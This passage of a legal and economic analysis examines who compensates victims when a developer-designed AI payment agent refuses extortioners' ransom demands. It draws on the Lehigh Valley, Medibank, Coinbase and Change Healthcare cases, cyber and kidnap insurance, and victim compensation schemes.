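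The court apparently never decided the motion. In June it sent the case back to state court, because the hospital group admitted that most of the people affected lived in Pennsylvania (Santoni, 2023, *Hospitals' Nude Photo Leak Suit Returned To Pa. State Court*). So the case didn't fill the gap that Volokh had found in the law on refusing to pay hackers.

### What the $65 million paid for

The hospital group agreed in 2024 to pay $65 million, and a state judge gave the settlement final approval that November. WHYY's *Patients at center of data breach case win $65M settlement* reports that the group continued to deny wrongdoing. Under the Lackawanna County Court of Common Pleas' *Settlement Agreement and Release*, an independent lawyer divided the fund into four tiers according to how badly the breach had exposed each person.

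| Who qualified | Share of the fund | Payment to each person |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone whose data the gang accessed, about 135,000 people | 11% | Up to $50, plus up to $5,000 for documented losses |
| People whose sensitive diagnoses or employment data the gang published | 2% | Up to $1,000 |
| People whose photographs, not counted as nude, the gang published | 7% | Up to $7,500 |
| People whose nude photographs the gang published, about 600 | 80% | Roughly $70,000 to $80,000 |

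Doe was to receive $125,000. The plaintiffs' lawyers were to get about $21.5 million of the fund, according to *LVHN Reaches Proposed $65M Settlement in Class-Action Suit Over Data Breaches*, an article on Saltz Mongeluzzi Bendesky's website. The notices to patients gave gross amounts, so the cheques may have been smaller than the amounts in the table.

The average is about $481 a person, close to the $400 that each patient loses in the clinic case. Most large data breaches settle for far less per person. Infosecurity Magazine's *The 10 Biggest Data Breach Settlements of 2026* (2026) lists $117 million from the cable company Comcast, whose breach may have exposed 35.1 million customers, and $80 million from the outsourcing firm Conduent for about 62 million people. That is around $3.30 and $1.30 each. The Lehigh Valley average is high because of the 600 people in the top tier, so it is a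 poor guide to what the clinic's patients could expect. If the extortioner published their diagnoses but no photographs, the second row of the table is a better guide.

The table also shows that 89% of the money was set aside for people whose information BlackCat had published. Someone whose data the gang stole but didn't publish could expect about $50. So although the case for liability rested largely on the theft, the amount depended mostly on whether the gang carried out its threat.

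This gives an extortioner leverage even if no court requires anyone to pay a ransom. If the hospital group would have owed only the first tier without publication, then publication cost it about $58 million. Paying $5 million would have made financial sense if it reduced the chance of publication by at least 9 percentage points. Digital Health Insights' *Lehigh Valley's $65M settlement* (2024) asks in its headline whether the settlement is a reason to pay the ransom. It clearly is for an organisation that cares only about its own costs and puts some trust in the gang.

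### Medibank

In November 2022, the Australian health insurer Medibank refused to pay extortioners who wanted about US$10 million, roughly a dollar for each person whose data they had taken. The extortioners published customers' records on the dark web. According to *Medibank civil penalty action*, a summary by the Australian privacy regulator (OAIC), the published data included names, home addresses and health claims with diagnosis and procedure numbers.

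In June 2024, the regulator asked the Federal Court to penalise Medibank. It alleges that Medibank failed to take reasonable steps to protect 9.7 million people's information between March 2021 and October 2022 (OAIC, 2024). That period ends before Medibank announced its refusal to pay, and the regulator didn't mention a ransom in its announcement. According to Mondaq's *Data Privacy And Information Security* (2026), the regulator objects to failings such as weak passwords, poor monitoring and remote access that didn't require a second proof of identity. Medibank is defending the case, and the court ordered the two sides to complete mediation by 30 September 2026.

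MLex's *Data Privacy & Security* lists several other proceedings. Customers brought two class actions in the Federal Court, and these later became one. Other customers complained to the regulator through three law firms, and Medibank sued the regulator to stop that complaint. Shareholders filed two suits in the Supreme Court of Victoria.

The customers' class action has been slow, partly because of a dispute over evidence. Medibank argued in March 2026 that Deloitte's report on the breach was mainly for legal advice, which would let Medibank withhold it from the customers (Sinha (2026), *Medibank's Deloitte data-breach report was for legal advice, Australian court hears*). The Full Federal Court refused Medibank permission to appeal in the class action (Medibank, *Media releases*). A Federal Court judge has set a trial over the breach for October 2027 (MLex (2026), *Medibank data-breach trial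 in Australia set for October 2027*).

Customers therefore seem to have recovered nothing through the courts almost four years after the leak. Medibank's *2026 full year results* (2026) put its cybercrime costs for the year at A$34.9 million, which includes security improvements and legal fees but not any future penalty or damages. If the regulator wins, the penalty will go to the government rather than to the people whose diagnoses were published.

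A recent Australian ruling suggests how the court may approach the regulator's case against Medibank. In 2026 the Federal Court imposed a A$2.5 million penalty on FIIG Securities, a financial firm, after some of its clients' data ended up on the dark web. Mondaq's *Australian Securities And Investments Commission v FIIG Securities Limited* (2026) explains that the court penalised years of underinvestment in security, not the attack itself. The ruling applied financial services law rather than the privacy law at issue in Medibank's case, but both cases concern what the company did before the extortioner attacked.

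### Coinbase

In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase announced that criminals had bribed overseas support staff to copy customers' data and were demanding $20 million to keep quiet. Coinbase refused to pay, offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to the criminals' arrest and conviction, and promised to repay customers who had been tricked into sending them money. It told investors that repairs and repayments might cost between $180 million and $400 million, at least nine times the ransom.

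A refuser can evidently compensate victims without a court order and without giving the extortioner anything. But Coinbase's promise covered money that customers had sent to the criminals before the announcement, so most of the compensation was for harm from the original theft rather than from the refusal. Stolen money is also easy to repay, because the amount is known and repayment puts the customer back where they started, which no payment could do for Jane Doe. Coinbase's customers also sued, complaining that the company had failed to protect their data.

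### An organisation that paid

In February 2024, BlackCat, the gang that had attacked Lehigh Valley, apparently attacked Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims for much of the United States. Saltz Mongeluzzi Bendesky's *Health System to Pay $65 Million After Hackers Leaked Nude Patient Photos*, a news article on the law firm's site, reports that the chief executive of Change Healthcare's owner, UnitedHealth, told Congress he had ordered the $22 million ransom payment and called it "one of the hardest decisions I've ever had to make".

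Paying the ransom didn't keep the data secret or prevent another demand. Within weeks a second gang, RansomHub, claimed to have the data, demanded more money and posted samples that included patients' information. A member of BlackCat who said he had carried out the attack complained that the gang had kept his share of the ransom, which may explain how the data reached RansomHub.

UnitedHealth was also sued, even though it paid the extortioners. Suits over the breach were still going in December 2025, when the US District Court for the District of Minnesota was considering whether to send one company's claim back to a state court (*In re Change Healthcare, Inc. Customer Data Security Breach Litigation*, 2025).

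This weakens the criticism of Lehigh Valley's refusal. BlackCat published the photographs after the refusal, but nobody knows whether it would have kept them private if it had been paid, and its conduct a year later gives reason to doubt it. Still, publishing samples of stolen data does less harm than releasing all of it in weekly batches, so paying may prevent some publication even if it doesn't prevent all of it.

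### Who would pay in the clinic case?

In these cases, claimants and regulators have mainly pursued the organisation that let the extortioner get the data, whether or not it later paid. In the clinic case, that organisation is the clinic. The developer didn't store the records or leave them unprotected, so the main claim in these cases wouldn't apply to it.

Victims' lawyers have a good practical reason to prefer arguing about security. A claim over the refusal depends on whether the gang would have kept its word if paid, but a patient who sues over security only has to show that reasonable precautions would probably have stopped the theft, because the gang couldn't have published records it never had.

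This offers the developer only limited reassurance, because Lehigh Valley both held the data and refused to pay. Its patients could get everything they wanted from one defendant without winning the argument about the refusal. With an AI agent, the clinic holds the data but the agent refuses to pay. If the clinic's security was reasonable, or if the clinic has no money, the patients can pursue only the developer, and only over the refusal. They would then have to win the argument that the Lehigh Valley settlement left undecided. A demand for punitive damages like Doe's would also be awkward for the developer, because a company that wrote its refusal policy in advance can't claim that the refusal wasn't deliberate.

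The clinic might also try to recover part of its settlement from the developer. Suppose it settles with its patients on terms like Lehigh Valley's, where 89% of the fund went to people whose information the gang had published. The director could accept that the clinic owed patients something for its poor security, but argue that it would have paid the ransom and that most of the bill is due to the developer's agent. Whether the clinic could recover the money would depend on its contract and on how likely it was that paying would have prevented publication, but the complaint is reasonable.

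The developer is in a worse position if the extortioner got in through its product. A payment agent may have access to the clinic's email, bank details and patient accounts, and an attacker who took control of it could use it to steal the records. The developer would then face the same kind of security claim as Lehigh Valley and Medibank, and its refusal policy would hardly matter.

None of this is settled law. A company may settle a weak claim to avoid publicity or the cost of a trial, and Lehigh Valley had unusually strong reasons to avoid a public trial about photographs of its cancer patients. The pattern is also of little use in the hostage variant. If a kidnapper seizes a visitor in the street outside the clinic, his leverage may not be the result of anyone's carelessness, in which case there is no security claim to bring. The hostage would have to argue that the refusal itself was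 wrong, and the injury could be far more serious than any data leak.

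## Would insurance pay for harm that follows a refusal?

Insurance would probably pay something to the clinic's patients but might pay nothing to an injured hostage. Cyber policies can cover claims over stolen data whether or not anyone paid a ransom, but they may exclude physical injury. General liability policies normally cover physical injury, but insurers have begun to exclude AI-related claims from them.

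| Policy | Does it pay the ransom? | Does it pay for harm after a refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic's cyber policy | Yes, if the insurer agrees first | Patients' legal claims over leaked data, but not the hostage's injury |
| The clinic's kidnap and ransom policy | Yes for a hostage, but not always for stolen data | Mostly expenses |
| The developer's professional liability policy | No | Perhaps, if the developer did something wrong |
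| The developer's general and product liability policy | No | The hostage's injury, unless an AI exclusion applies |
| The victim's own policies | No | Medical bills, but little for lost privacy |

A hostage's health insurance could pay the medical bills without proof that anyone was at fault. The patients are unlikely to have a policy that pays $400 because strangers can read their records.

### The clinic's cyber policy

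Beazley's *Renewal Schedule* (2026) sets out the insurer's cyber policy for a British sports association. The policy covers up to £500,000 for extortion, including threats to disclose personal data, but reimburses a ransom only if Beazley agreed to it in writing beforehand. It also covers damages the policyholder owes over a data breach, whether or not anyone paid a ransom. PLF's *Cyber Liability & Breach Response Endorsement* (2026), written for American law firms, has the same structure.

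A policy like this could help the clinic's patients, within limits. Beazley pays only what the policyholder is "legally obligated to pay", so patients without a legal claim would get no damages. The clinic couldn't promise to compensate them, as Coinbase promised its customers, and then claim the money from Beazley, because the policy forbids the clinic to admit liability or settle claims without Beazley's consent. The ransom and the damages come out of the same £500,000, so paying a ransom that fails to prevent publication would leave less for the patients.

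After paying the patients, the insurer could use the clinic's legal rights to sue the developer. The insurer would have no better rights than the clinic, so a contract that limited the developer's liability to $30,000 would limit the insurer's claim too.

### When insurance covers only the ransom

A policy that reimburses only the ransom gives the clinic a reason to pay. In the invented figures used earlier, the extortioner publishes the records after 80% of refusals and 20% of payments. Suppose the clinic expects to owe the patients only a tenth of their $2 million loss, because most have no legal claim. The table shows the clinic's expected out-of-pocket cost, ignoring any deductible.

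| The clinic's insurance | If it pays the ransom | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| None | $240,000 | $160,000 |
| Ransom only | $40,000 | $160,000 |
| Liability only | $200,000 | $0 |
| Both | $0 | $0 |

An uninsured clinic would save money by refusing. With ransom cover alone, it would save money by paying, because the insurer would provide the $200,000. With liability cover alone, it would have a strong financial reason to refuse. If one insurer provided both, the clinic would have no financial preference, but the insurer would face a cost of $240,000 if the clinic paid and $160,000 if it refused, so it would probably withhold its consent to pay.

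That decision would suit the insurer much better than the patients. Paying would reduce the patients' expected loss by $1.2 million, but the insurer counts only the part of their loss that the clinic legally owes.

If the clinic's agent never pays ransoms, the clinic will never use its ransom cover. It should ask for a lower premium on that part of the policy and spend the savings on more liability cover.

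### Kidnap and ransom policies

The Hartford's *Kidnap and Ransom/Extortion Coverage Part* (2023) reimburses expenses, some incidental legal losses, and ransom the policyholder has paid, so there is no ransom to reimburse if the agent refuses.

Coverage also depends on whom the threatener seizes and where. AIG's *Crisis Complete (Corporate) 2.1*, a British policy wording, covers threats against a company's guests and customers while they are on its premises. A patient seized in the waiting room would be covered, but a visitor seized in the street outside probably wouldn't be.

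The AIG policy's definition of extortion excludes threats of a cyber attack. If an attack happens, the policy pays only for security and crisis management. The clinic would therefore need a cyber policy to cover a ransom for its patients' records.

### How kidnap insurers keep ransoms low

Insurance that pays ransoms could easily make kidnapping more profitable. Anja Shortland, a political economist at King's College London, explains in Good Authority's *Kidnapping for ransom works like a market* (2016) how insurers try to prevent this. After a kidnapping, the insurer sends an experienced consultant, who checks whether the caller has a living hostage, advises on bargaining, reassures the family when the threats come, and manages the delivery of the money. Most kidnappings end with a payment of thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Shortland reports that about 98% of insured victims of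 criminal kidnapping come home safely, but she gives no matching figure for uninsured victims.

The consultants bargain slowly on purpose. Intersec's *Held to ransom* compares the process to wringing out a towel. The kidnappers keep squeezing until holding the hostage costs more than they can still get. Companies don't tell employees that they have kidnap insurance, and preferably a relatively poor party, such as the family, leads the negotiation.

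Each insurer is tempted to pay too large a ransom to settle quickly, because future victims and their insurers bear most of the cost. In Somalia, a few very large ransoms set off a boom in piracy. Insurers can't write a contract against overpaying, since ransoms vary so much that nobody could prove a breach. Shortland argues in *Governing Kidnap for Ransom* (2017) that the Lloyd's of London insurance market solves this problem by acting as a club. About 20 firms there compete to sell kidnap insurance but share information and follow the same rules, and Lloyd's can expel a firm that breaks them.

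An AI that never negotiates would remove most of these protections. Nobody would check that the hostage was alive or stall the kidnappers. Kidnappers would also have less reason to behave well. Insurers can discipline a gang that kills its hostages, but an AI that refuses everyone treats that gang the same as one that keeps its word.

Bargaining can also limit what criminals earn while putting fewer people in danger. Suppose one target pays a $200,000 demand one time in ten, and another always bargains it down to $20,000. A threatener earns $20,000 per threat on average from either, but the first target's refusals leave nine victims in ten exposed to the threatened harm. Never paying deters better than either policy if threateners believe the target won't pay.

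Much of this may not work for stolen data, because files cost almost nothing to keep, while a hostage is expensive to guard and feed. *Insurance as Crime Governance*, a report from the London security think tank RUSI, draws on a workshop with 25 specialists in kidnap and ransomware, who agreed that kidnap insurers' methods could not serve as a blueprint for ransomware. According to the report, cyber insurers had not agreed on how best to negotiate, had found no tactics for driving down ransoms, especially for stolen data, and had built nothing like the club at Lloyd's.

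So a refusal policy gives up much more in the hostage variant than in the clinic case. Shortland's account also gives a reason to be wary of using governments as a model for refusal. She says governments often make concessions despite their public commitments, and kidnappers torture or kill citizens of countries that refuse, to put pressure on other countries.

### The developer's cover

If the patients or the hostage sued the developer, it would turn to its insurers. Professional liability cover, also called errors and omissions cover, pays for claims that a company did its work badly. The law firm Stewarts points out in *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) that such a policy generally requires an alleged wrongful act by the company itself, not just harm caused by an AI agent. The patients could allege that the developer hid its refusal policy or failed to pass on the threat.

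The hostage's claim fits better under general liability cover, which pays for physical injury and often includes injury from products. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) notes that many AI losses still fall within traditional policies like these, but that insurers are adding exclusions. Verisk, a company that writes the standard forms most American commercial insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes what each one removes:

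- **CG 40 47** excludes physical injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" such as defamation.
- **CG 40 48** excludes only personal and advertising injury, so the hostage's claim would survive.
- **CG 35 08** excludes physical injury and property damage under the part of the policy that covers products.

A payment agent may not count as generative AI. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* distinguishes AI that creates text or images from AI that processes data and makes decisions. An agent built on a language model does both when it turns down a demand. *The coverage gap*, a newsletter article, describes the forms' definition as broad enough to include automated decision-making. Verisk is considering separate exclusions for AI agents, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, reprinted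 from the Wall Street Journal.

*The coverage gap* reports that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked state regulators to let them go further and exclude AI claims from standard corporate policies. Berkley's proposed wording would exclude claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. That could affect the clinic's coverage as well as the developer's, because the clinic used the agent. AIG told regulators it had no plans to apply its exclusions yet.

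Most policies still don't mention AI. The insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risks fall under such policies, Hindustan Times reports. That may help a developer that makes a claim this year, but its policy could exclude AI when it is next renewed.

Insurers also sell specialist AI cover. Mondaq's *Insuring AI* says that standalone AI policies typically cover less and have lower limits than extensions to existing policies. The reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million in cover for errors by AI models. If an agent refused a kidnapper's demand as designed, its developer would have trouble arguing that the refusal was an error.

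### Exclusions for intent, crime and war

Many policies exclude a policyholder's intentional acts. Stewarts suggests that companies should start from the position that an AI agent's independent conduct isn't intentional wrongdoing by the company, because intent is a human state of mind. This argument helps a company whose agent acts against its design more than it helps the clinic's developer, whose agent did what it was designed to do. The developer has a better argument that it intended the refusal but not the injury.

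American general liability policies commonly exclude injury that the policyholder expected or intended. On the invented figures, a developer with 1,000 clients expects about 24 executed threats a year, and an insurer might cite that forecast to deny coverage. But a carmaker can insure against claims over defective brakes even though it expects some of its cars to crash.

The clinic should have less trouble. Beazley's policy excludes crimes and knowing violations of the law by the policyholder, not by the extortioner. But it defines an unauthorised disclosure as one without the "consent or acquiescence" of the organisation's senior people, so an insurer could argue that a director who refused to pay had acquiesced. That argument looks weak because the theft of the data is enough for a claim, and it is weaker still when the director wanted to pay.

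Beazley also excludes cyber attacks by states that seriously disrupt another country's essential services, including health services. The exclusion wouldn't apply to an attack on a single clinic, but it might apply to a state-backed attack on hundreds, so the policy could fail to pay when clinics most need it. The exclusion doesn't apply to a terrorist group acting on its own, and AIG's crisis policy lists terrorism among the events it insures.

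### When every clinic has the same agent

Suppose one insurer covers all the patients' losses at 1,000 clinics that use the agent. At the earlier attack rate of 3% a year, it should expect 30 attacks a year costing $1.6 million each, or $48 million in total. It would need to charge each clinic $48,000 a year to cover those losses, plus a share of its own costs.

If the attacks are independent, that forecast is fairly reliable. In about 95 years out of 100, attackers would publish the records of 15 to 33 clinics, costing the insurer $30 million to $66 million.

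Attacks on clinics that share an agent are unlikely to be independent. One threatener might want revenge on the developer or a reputation for carrying out his threats. Every clinic's agent would give him the same answer, and no director could make an exception by paying. If he attacked 20% of the clinics in a year, the losses would be $320 million. The insurer would be $272 million short, and even Munich Re's highest limit would cover less than a sixth of those losses.

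The amount the insurer pays could also depend heavily on the wording of the developer's own policy. As Stewarts points out, thousands of actions by AI agents might count as one event or many. Suppose the policy covers up to $50 million per event after a $1 million deductible, and 160 of the 200 attacks end in publication. If they all count as one event, the insurer pays $50 million. If each counts as a separate event, it pays $160 million, provided there is no annual limit.

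Insurers have to keep money ready for a very bad year, which raises the premium even in ordinary years. Suppose a very bad year happens once in 50 years, and investors want a 10% annual return on the money they set aside. The table compares the refusing agent with one that always pays. On the earlier figures, extortioners attack 10% of the paying agent's clinics in an ordinary year, at a cost of $600,000 each. In a bad year, they attack 20% of either agent's clinics.

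| Yearly cost per clinic | Agent refuses | Agent pays |
|---|---|---|
| Losses in an ordinary year | $48,000 | $60,000 |
| Extra losses from bad years, averaged over time | $5,440 | $1,200 |
| Return on the money set aside | $27,200 | $6,000 |
| Total | $80,640 | $67,200 |

Refusing looked $12,000 cheaper in the earlier comparison, but it is now $13,440 more expensive. A threatener who wants money has more reason to attack clinics that pay, so those clinics may well have more bad years. A developer that claims its policy saves money overall should still include the cost of insuring against the worst year.

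### What reinsurance and the state could do

Reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, can use the same reserves to cover many risks, such as a mass attack on clinics, a Florida hurricane and a Japanese earthquake, because these are unlikely to happen in the same year. If that cut the return on those reserves by three-quarters, the totals in the table would fall to $60,240 for the refusing agent and $62,700 for the paying one, making refusal slightly cheaper again.

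But reinsurance works less well when many kinds of business depend on the same AI model. *The coverage gap* reports that Kevin Kalinich of Aon thinks insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss from a single company. He worries more about one failure in a widely used model causing thousands of claims at once. A refusal policy built into such a model could affect banks, schools and hospitals as well as clinics.

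The state can take on losses too large for private insurers. Some insurance industry officials have called for the US government to provide a backstop for AI liability, and terrorism insurance offers precedents. Britain set up Pool Re in 1993, after IRA bombings in London, to reinsure terrorist damage to commercial property with the Treasury's support. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, the US government shares insurers' largest losses from terrorist acts that it has certified. Neither scheme was designed to cover extortion for money, such as when an extortioner publishes medical records.

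Suppose the state covered all losses above $100 million a year for the 1,000 clinics. The insurer would then need to set aside $52 million for a bad year instead of $272 million. The state would expect to pay $220 million once in 50 years, so it should charge each clinic about $4,400 a year. If it charged nothing, taxpayers would be subsidising the refusal policy, and the developer would have less reason to limit how many clinics a single threatener could harm.

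Insurers could instead make safer behaviour a condition of cover. Because Beazley must approve a ransom in advance, an agent that delays payment and immediately contacts the insurer would fit the policy better than one that pays at once. Such an agent would also put the kidnapper in touch with a trained negotiator, which a flat refusal doesn't do.

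## How could a compensation scheme pay victims without encouraging threats?

Liability insurance helps only people with a good legal claim, which most of the clinic's patients probably don't have. A compensation scheme could pay them anyway. But anyone who has to pay when a threat is carried out has a reason to give in to the threatener. A scheme avoids this if nobody's bill depends on whether the threat is carried out, though it then needs some other way to make developers careful.

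### Why the victims should be paid

Suppose extortioners attack less often because the agent refuses to pay, as defenders of refusal hope. Many people benefit, but the remaining harm falls on a few who never agreed to it. On the invented figures used earlier, the clinic saves $20,000 a year by refusing, and its patients lose an extra $8,000. The clinic could cover that extra loss in full and still keep $12,000, so it has no good excuse for leaving the patients worse off.

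A patient whose diagnosis is already online can fairly ask for the full $400, not just the $67 or so that would make up this extra loss. The clinic's savings wouldn't cover that, so the rest has to come from the developer, other clinics or the state.

In the hostage variant, an injured hostage seems to have at least as good a claim to compensation as someone injured by a vaccine, since most people choose to be vaccinated and the hostage did not choose to be at risk. The developer could say the hostage was unlucky, because a successful policy might make everyone safer in advance. But vaccines also make almost everyone safer, and the United States still pays the few people they injure, using a tax on each dose. That programme has compensated about one person for every million doses, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026), a report from HRSA, the federal agency that runs it.

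The argument depends on refusals deterring attacks. If refusing doesn't reduce attacks at all, the patients lose an extra $120,000 a year, and the clinic's $20,000 covers a sixth of that loss. The victims then have a stronger complaint, because the policy was unjustified, but there is much less money to share.

Tran (2025), in *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI*, makes a related argument about regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test new technology under official supervision with some legal exemptions. She argues that the state becomes a "co-producer of legal risk" by designing and supervising these tests, and therefore owes compensation to people who are harmed. The same reasoning applies where a law forbids a public clinic to pay a ransom, because the state makes the clinic refuse for everyone's benefit and so has a good reason to compensate patients who are harmed.

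### Liability as leverage

Extortionists already use their targets' legal problems against them. *GDPR Gambit*, a blog post by the security firm KELA, quotes a ransom note from the gang Suncrypt that mentions European data protection law: "Don't want to pay to us, pay 10x more to the government." In 2023 a group called Ransomed demanded between €50,000 and €200,000, less than many fines under that law. Researchers found little evidence that the group had carried out the attacks it claimed, according to The Record's *Pay our ransom instead of a GDPR fine*.

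In 2025, the ransomware gang Qilin added a "Call Lawyer" button for the criminals who use its software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Group Qilin Offers Legal Counsel to Affiliates* (2025) reports that the service promises to assess the lawsuits and legal costs a victim is likely to face. Qilin told its customers that a lawyer's mere appearance in the chat could raise the ransom. According to the security training company SANS, the laws the extortionists wanted to stress include HIPAA, which protects American patients' records.

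Britain's data protection regulator has removed one version of this argument by saying that paying a ransom won't count as mitigation or lower a penalty, according to the law firm BCLP's article *Ransomware why paying up earns no credit*. But damages are harder to separate from the threat, because publication adds to the patients' losses, as the Lehigh Valley settlement reflected.

Suppose the developer owes *L* whenever the clinic's records appear online. If it considers only its own costs, excluding reputation, it will pay the extortioner up to (*p* − *q*) × *L*, where *p* and *q* are again the chances of publication after a refusal and after a payment. With *p* = 0.8, *q* = 0.2 and *L* = $2 million, that is $1.2 million, six times the original demand. The extortioner can then threaten the developer directly, even if the clinic's director doesn't care about the patients.

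The table compares four ways of charging a developer with 1,000 clinics, whose patients together lose an expected $48 million a year.

| What the developer pays | Most it would pay to stop one publication | What it saves a year by halving publications |
|---|---|---|
| All the patients' losses | $1.2 million | $24 million |
| An equal share of a levy that covers ten similar developers' claims | $120,000 | $2.4 million |
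| A fixed levy that never changes | $0 | $0 |
| A levy based on the agent's design | $0 | Up to $24 million |

Splitting the cost among ten developers cuts the extortioner's leverage by nine-tenths, but it cuts the reward for a safer design by the same proportion. Any charge that rises with the number of executed threats has this trade-off, because a developer can keep that number down by giving in to the extortioner as well as by making its design safer. A levy based on design avoids the problem because the developer has already paid it when the demand arrives.

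### Would a levy based on design work?

*Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, suggests that insurers could charge less for systems with certain safeguards and more for systems that can drift without constraint. A public fund could do the same. It might give a discount to a developer whose agent reports threats immediately, refers threats to life to a trained person, and has no access to patient records it doesn't need.

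Clinics could contribute too, at a rate based on their security. The fund could raise a clinic's rate after a break-in, as long as the increase was the same whether or not the extortioner published the records. The clinic might then pay him to keep the break-in secret, so the fund would need to require clinics to report break-ins and impose a much larger penalty for hiding them.

The design levy's weakness is that the developer saves the full $24 million in the table only if the regulator can recognise a design that halves the harm. There is very little evidence about which designs do, so developers might spend money on whatever earns a discount instead of on what works.

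A scheme that ignores results may lose a useful incentive to prevent harm, as British payment fraud illustrates. Since October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse customers whom criminals trick into sending them money, with the sending and receiving firms each paying half. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, found that monthly losses were about 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The five firms that had received the most fraud for their size cut their rates by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut theirs by at most 23%. Fraud has many causes, and the rule affected every firm at once, so the evaluators couldn't isolate its effect. Still, the pattern suggests that firms do more to prevent harm when they have to pay for it.

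Payment firms can safely bear this cost because a fraudster deceives the customer and gains nothing from the bank's later loss. But an extortioner can announce the loss in advance and offer to prevent it for a price.

The regulator would also have to decide whether to charge more for an agent that never pays. A higher charge seems fair because such an agent leaves patients worse off on the invented figures, but if refusal deters extortioners, a charge large enough to make developers abandon refusal would bring the attacks back. While the evidence on deterrence is poor, it seems safer to charge the same whether or not an agent ever pays, and to vary the levy only with the agent's other safeguards.

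The extortioner could then threaten the fund, which would lose $2 million if he published. The law that creates the fund should forbid it from paying threateners.

### Can compensation make a threat less effective?

When the harm is financial, a promise of compensation can weaken the threat. Suppose the director cares as much about the patients' money as about the clinic's. With the invented figures, paying $200,000 saves the patients an expected $1.2 million, so the director wants to pay. If a fund covers five-sixths of each patient's loss, paying saves the patients only $200,000, and the director gains nothing by it. This works only if the director doesn't care about the fund's losses, but a public-spirited director might care about them.

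Money would be better spent on reducing the harm, for example by quickly replacing patients' account numbers. The published records would then be less useful to criminals, and there would be less loss for anyone to bear.

Neither approach works for death or permanent injury. If the fund promises $1 million to a dead hostage's family, the director still has just as much reason to save the hostage. The promise might even do harm if the developer came to regard injuries as already paid for. The family should still receive the money, but the payment is unlikely to discourage kidnappers.

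### What existing schemes do

Four existing schemes pay people for harm that they may never recover from the person who caused it.

| Scheme | Who pays | Who qualifies | Limits | Right to sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American states' crime-victim compensation | Mostly offenders' fines and fees, with federal grants | Mainly people injured in violent crimes and the families of those killed | Usually tens of thousands of dollars | Kept, but victims repay the scheme from any damages |
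| US Victims of State Sponsored Terrorism Fund | Mostly money from federal enforcement cases | Mainly people with a court judgment against a state sponsor of terrorism | A share of the available money, counting at most $20 million of one person's claim | Most have already sued and won |
| US vaccine injury programme | A tax on vaccine doses | People injured by a covered vaccine | $250,000 for pain and suffering, and $250,000 for a death | They must claim here first, and accepting an award ends the right to sue the maker |
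| British payment fraud reimbursement | Payment firms | Consumers tricked into making payments within Britain | £85,000 per claim | Kept |

A state crime-victim scheme could help pay an injured hostage's medical bills, but it would do little for the 5,000 patients, since these schemes generally don't cover purely financial losses.

The terrorism fund pays large sums but far less than it owes. In January 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced $2.825 billion for nearly 22,000 people, an average of about $128,000, which brought the fund's total to over $10 billion. Unpaid claims had passed $120 billion a year earlier, according to the legal services firm Neural IT. The law gives half the money to victims of the September 11 attacks and half to everyone else, then divides each half in proportion to unpaid claims, according to a copy published by CustomsMobile. Edgeworth Economics' *An Empirical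 Analysis of Payments to Victims of the September 11th Attacks* (2026), which three September 11 widows commissioned, argues that the results are unfair to September 11 families.

Paying claims in proportion to the money available keeps a fund solvent but leaves victims with too little in a bad year. If a fund collected $48 million and extortioners attacked a fifth of the 1,000 clinics, the fund could cover only 15% of the losses, or $60 per patient. A fund financed by ransoms that the police seize from gangs would lose income as more targets refused to pay.

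The vaccine programme has paid out about $5.7 billion since it began, including about $650 million to lawyers. It takes two to three years on average to decide a claim, which is slow for a scheme that doesn't require proof of fault. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that victims receive roughly half of the money awarded in ordinary injury litigation, compared with an estimated 85% in the vaccine programme. The share was lower from October 2025 to the start of August 2026, when claimants received 72% of what the programme paid out and lawyers received the rest.

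In Britain, the Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that firms repaid £316 million between October 2024 and March 2026, or 88% of the money lost in qualifying claims. Frontier Economics put the rate at 65% using a broader count of payment scams, which included some that the rule doesn't cover. The scheme costs firms an extra £44 million to £56 million a year in prevention and administration, which is less than the estimated fall in fraud, though critics quoted by Payment Expert (2026) call it an "expensive refund mechanism".

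New Zealand's banks reimburse such victims only if the bank failed to meet its own anti-scam commitments, according to National Law Review's *Compensating Victims of Deep Fake Fraud* (2026). A similar rule for AI agents would pay the patients nothing when the developer had done everything right. They would need a fund most in that case, because they would have no claim based on fault.

### Florida's convenience stores

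Florida offers a model for protecting careful developers from lawsuits. State law requires convenience stores to have cameras, good lighting, a silent alarm, and a drop safe or similar device that restricts access to cash (Florida Senate, *Convenience business security*, 2023). Stores must also limit the cash on hand after 11 p.m. and post a notice at the entrance saying that the register contains $50 or less. Under a separate section, a store that substantially follows these and related rules gains "a presumption against liability" for crimes that outsiders commit on its premises (Florida Senate, *Limitation on premises liability*, 2023). The wording was the same in the 2025 statutes, according to the law firm Syfert's *Florida Statute 768.0705* (2025). Florida has since created a similar presumption for apartment buildings (Jimerson Firm, *The Florida Business Owners Security Checklist*,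 2026).

The protection depends on precautions that an inspector can check before any robbery. It doesn't depend on whether the clerk hands over the money, so a robber can't use the store's fear of a lawsuit to make the clerk obey. An equivalent for AI agents might require the developer to:

- publish the refusal policy and explain it to each client before the sale
- limit how much the agent can pay without a person's approval
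- make the agent report every threat to the client immediately
- refer threats to life to a trained person who is always on call
- keep a record of what the agent did

After a serious crime, Florida also requires a store to add a precaution, such as a security guard or a second employee at night. A robbery triggers this duty even if the clerk gives the robber everything he wants. A developer could likewise be required to review its safeguards after every serious threat, not just those that end in harm.

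The law protects stores but doesn't pay the people who get hurt in them. A developer should therefore have to contribute to a compensation fund in return for the same protection. That protection should cover only the refusal, so a developer that lied to the clinic about who controlled its money could still be sued for the lie.

### Would the proposed AI schemes cover an executed threat?

Compensation for harm involving AI is rare. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) found that victims received compensation in 65 of the incidents it examined, about 6%. AI companies provided it in 53 of those cases.

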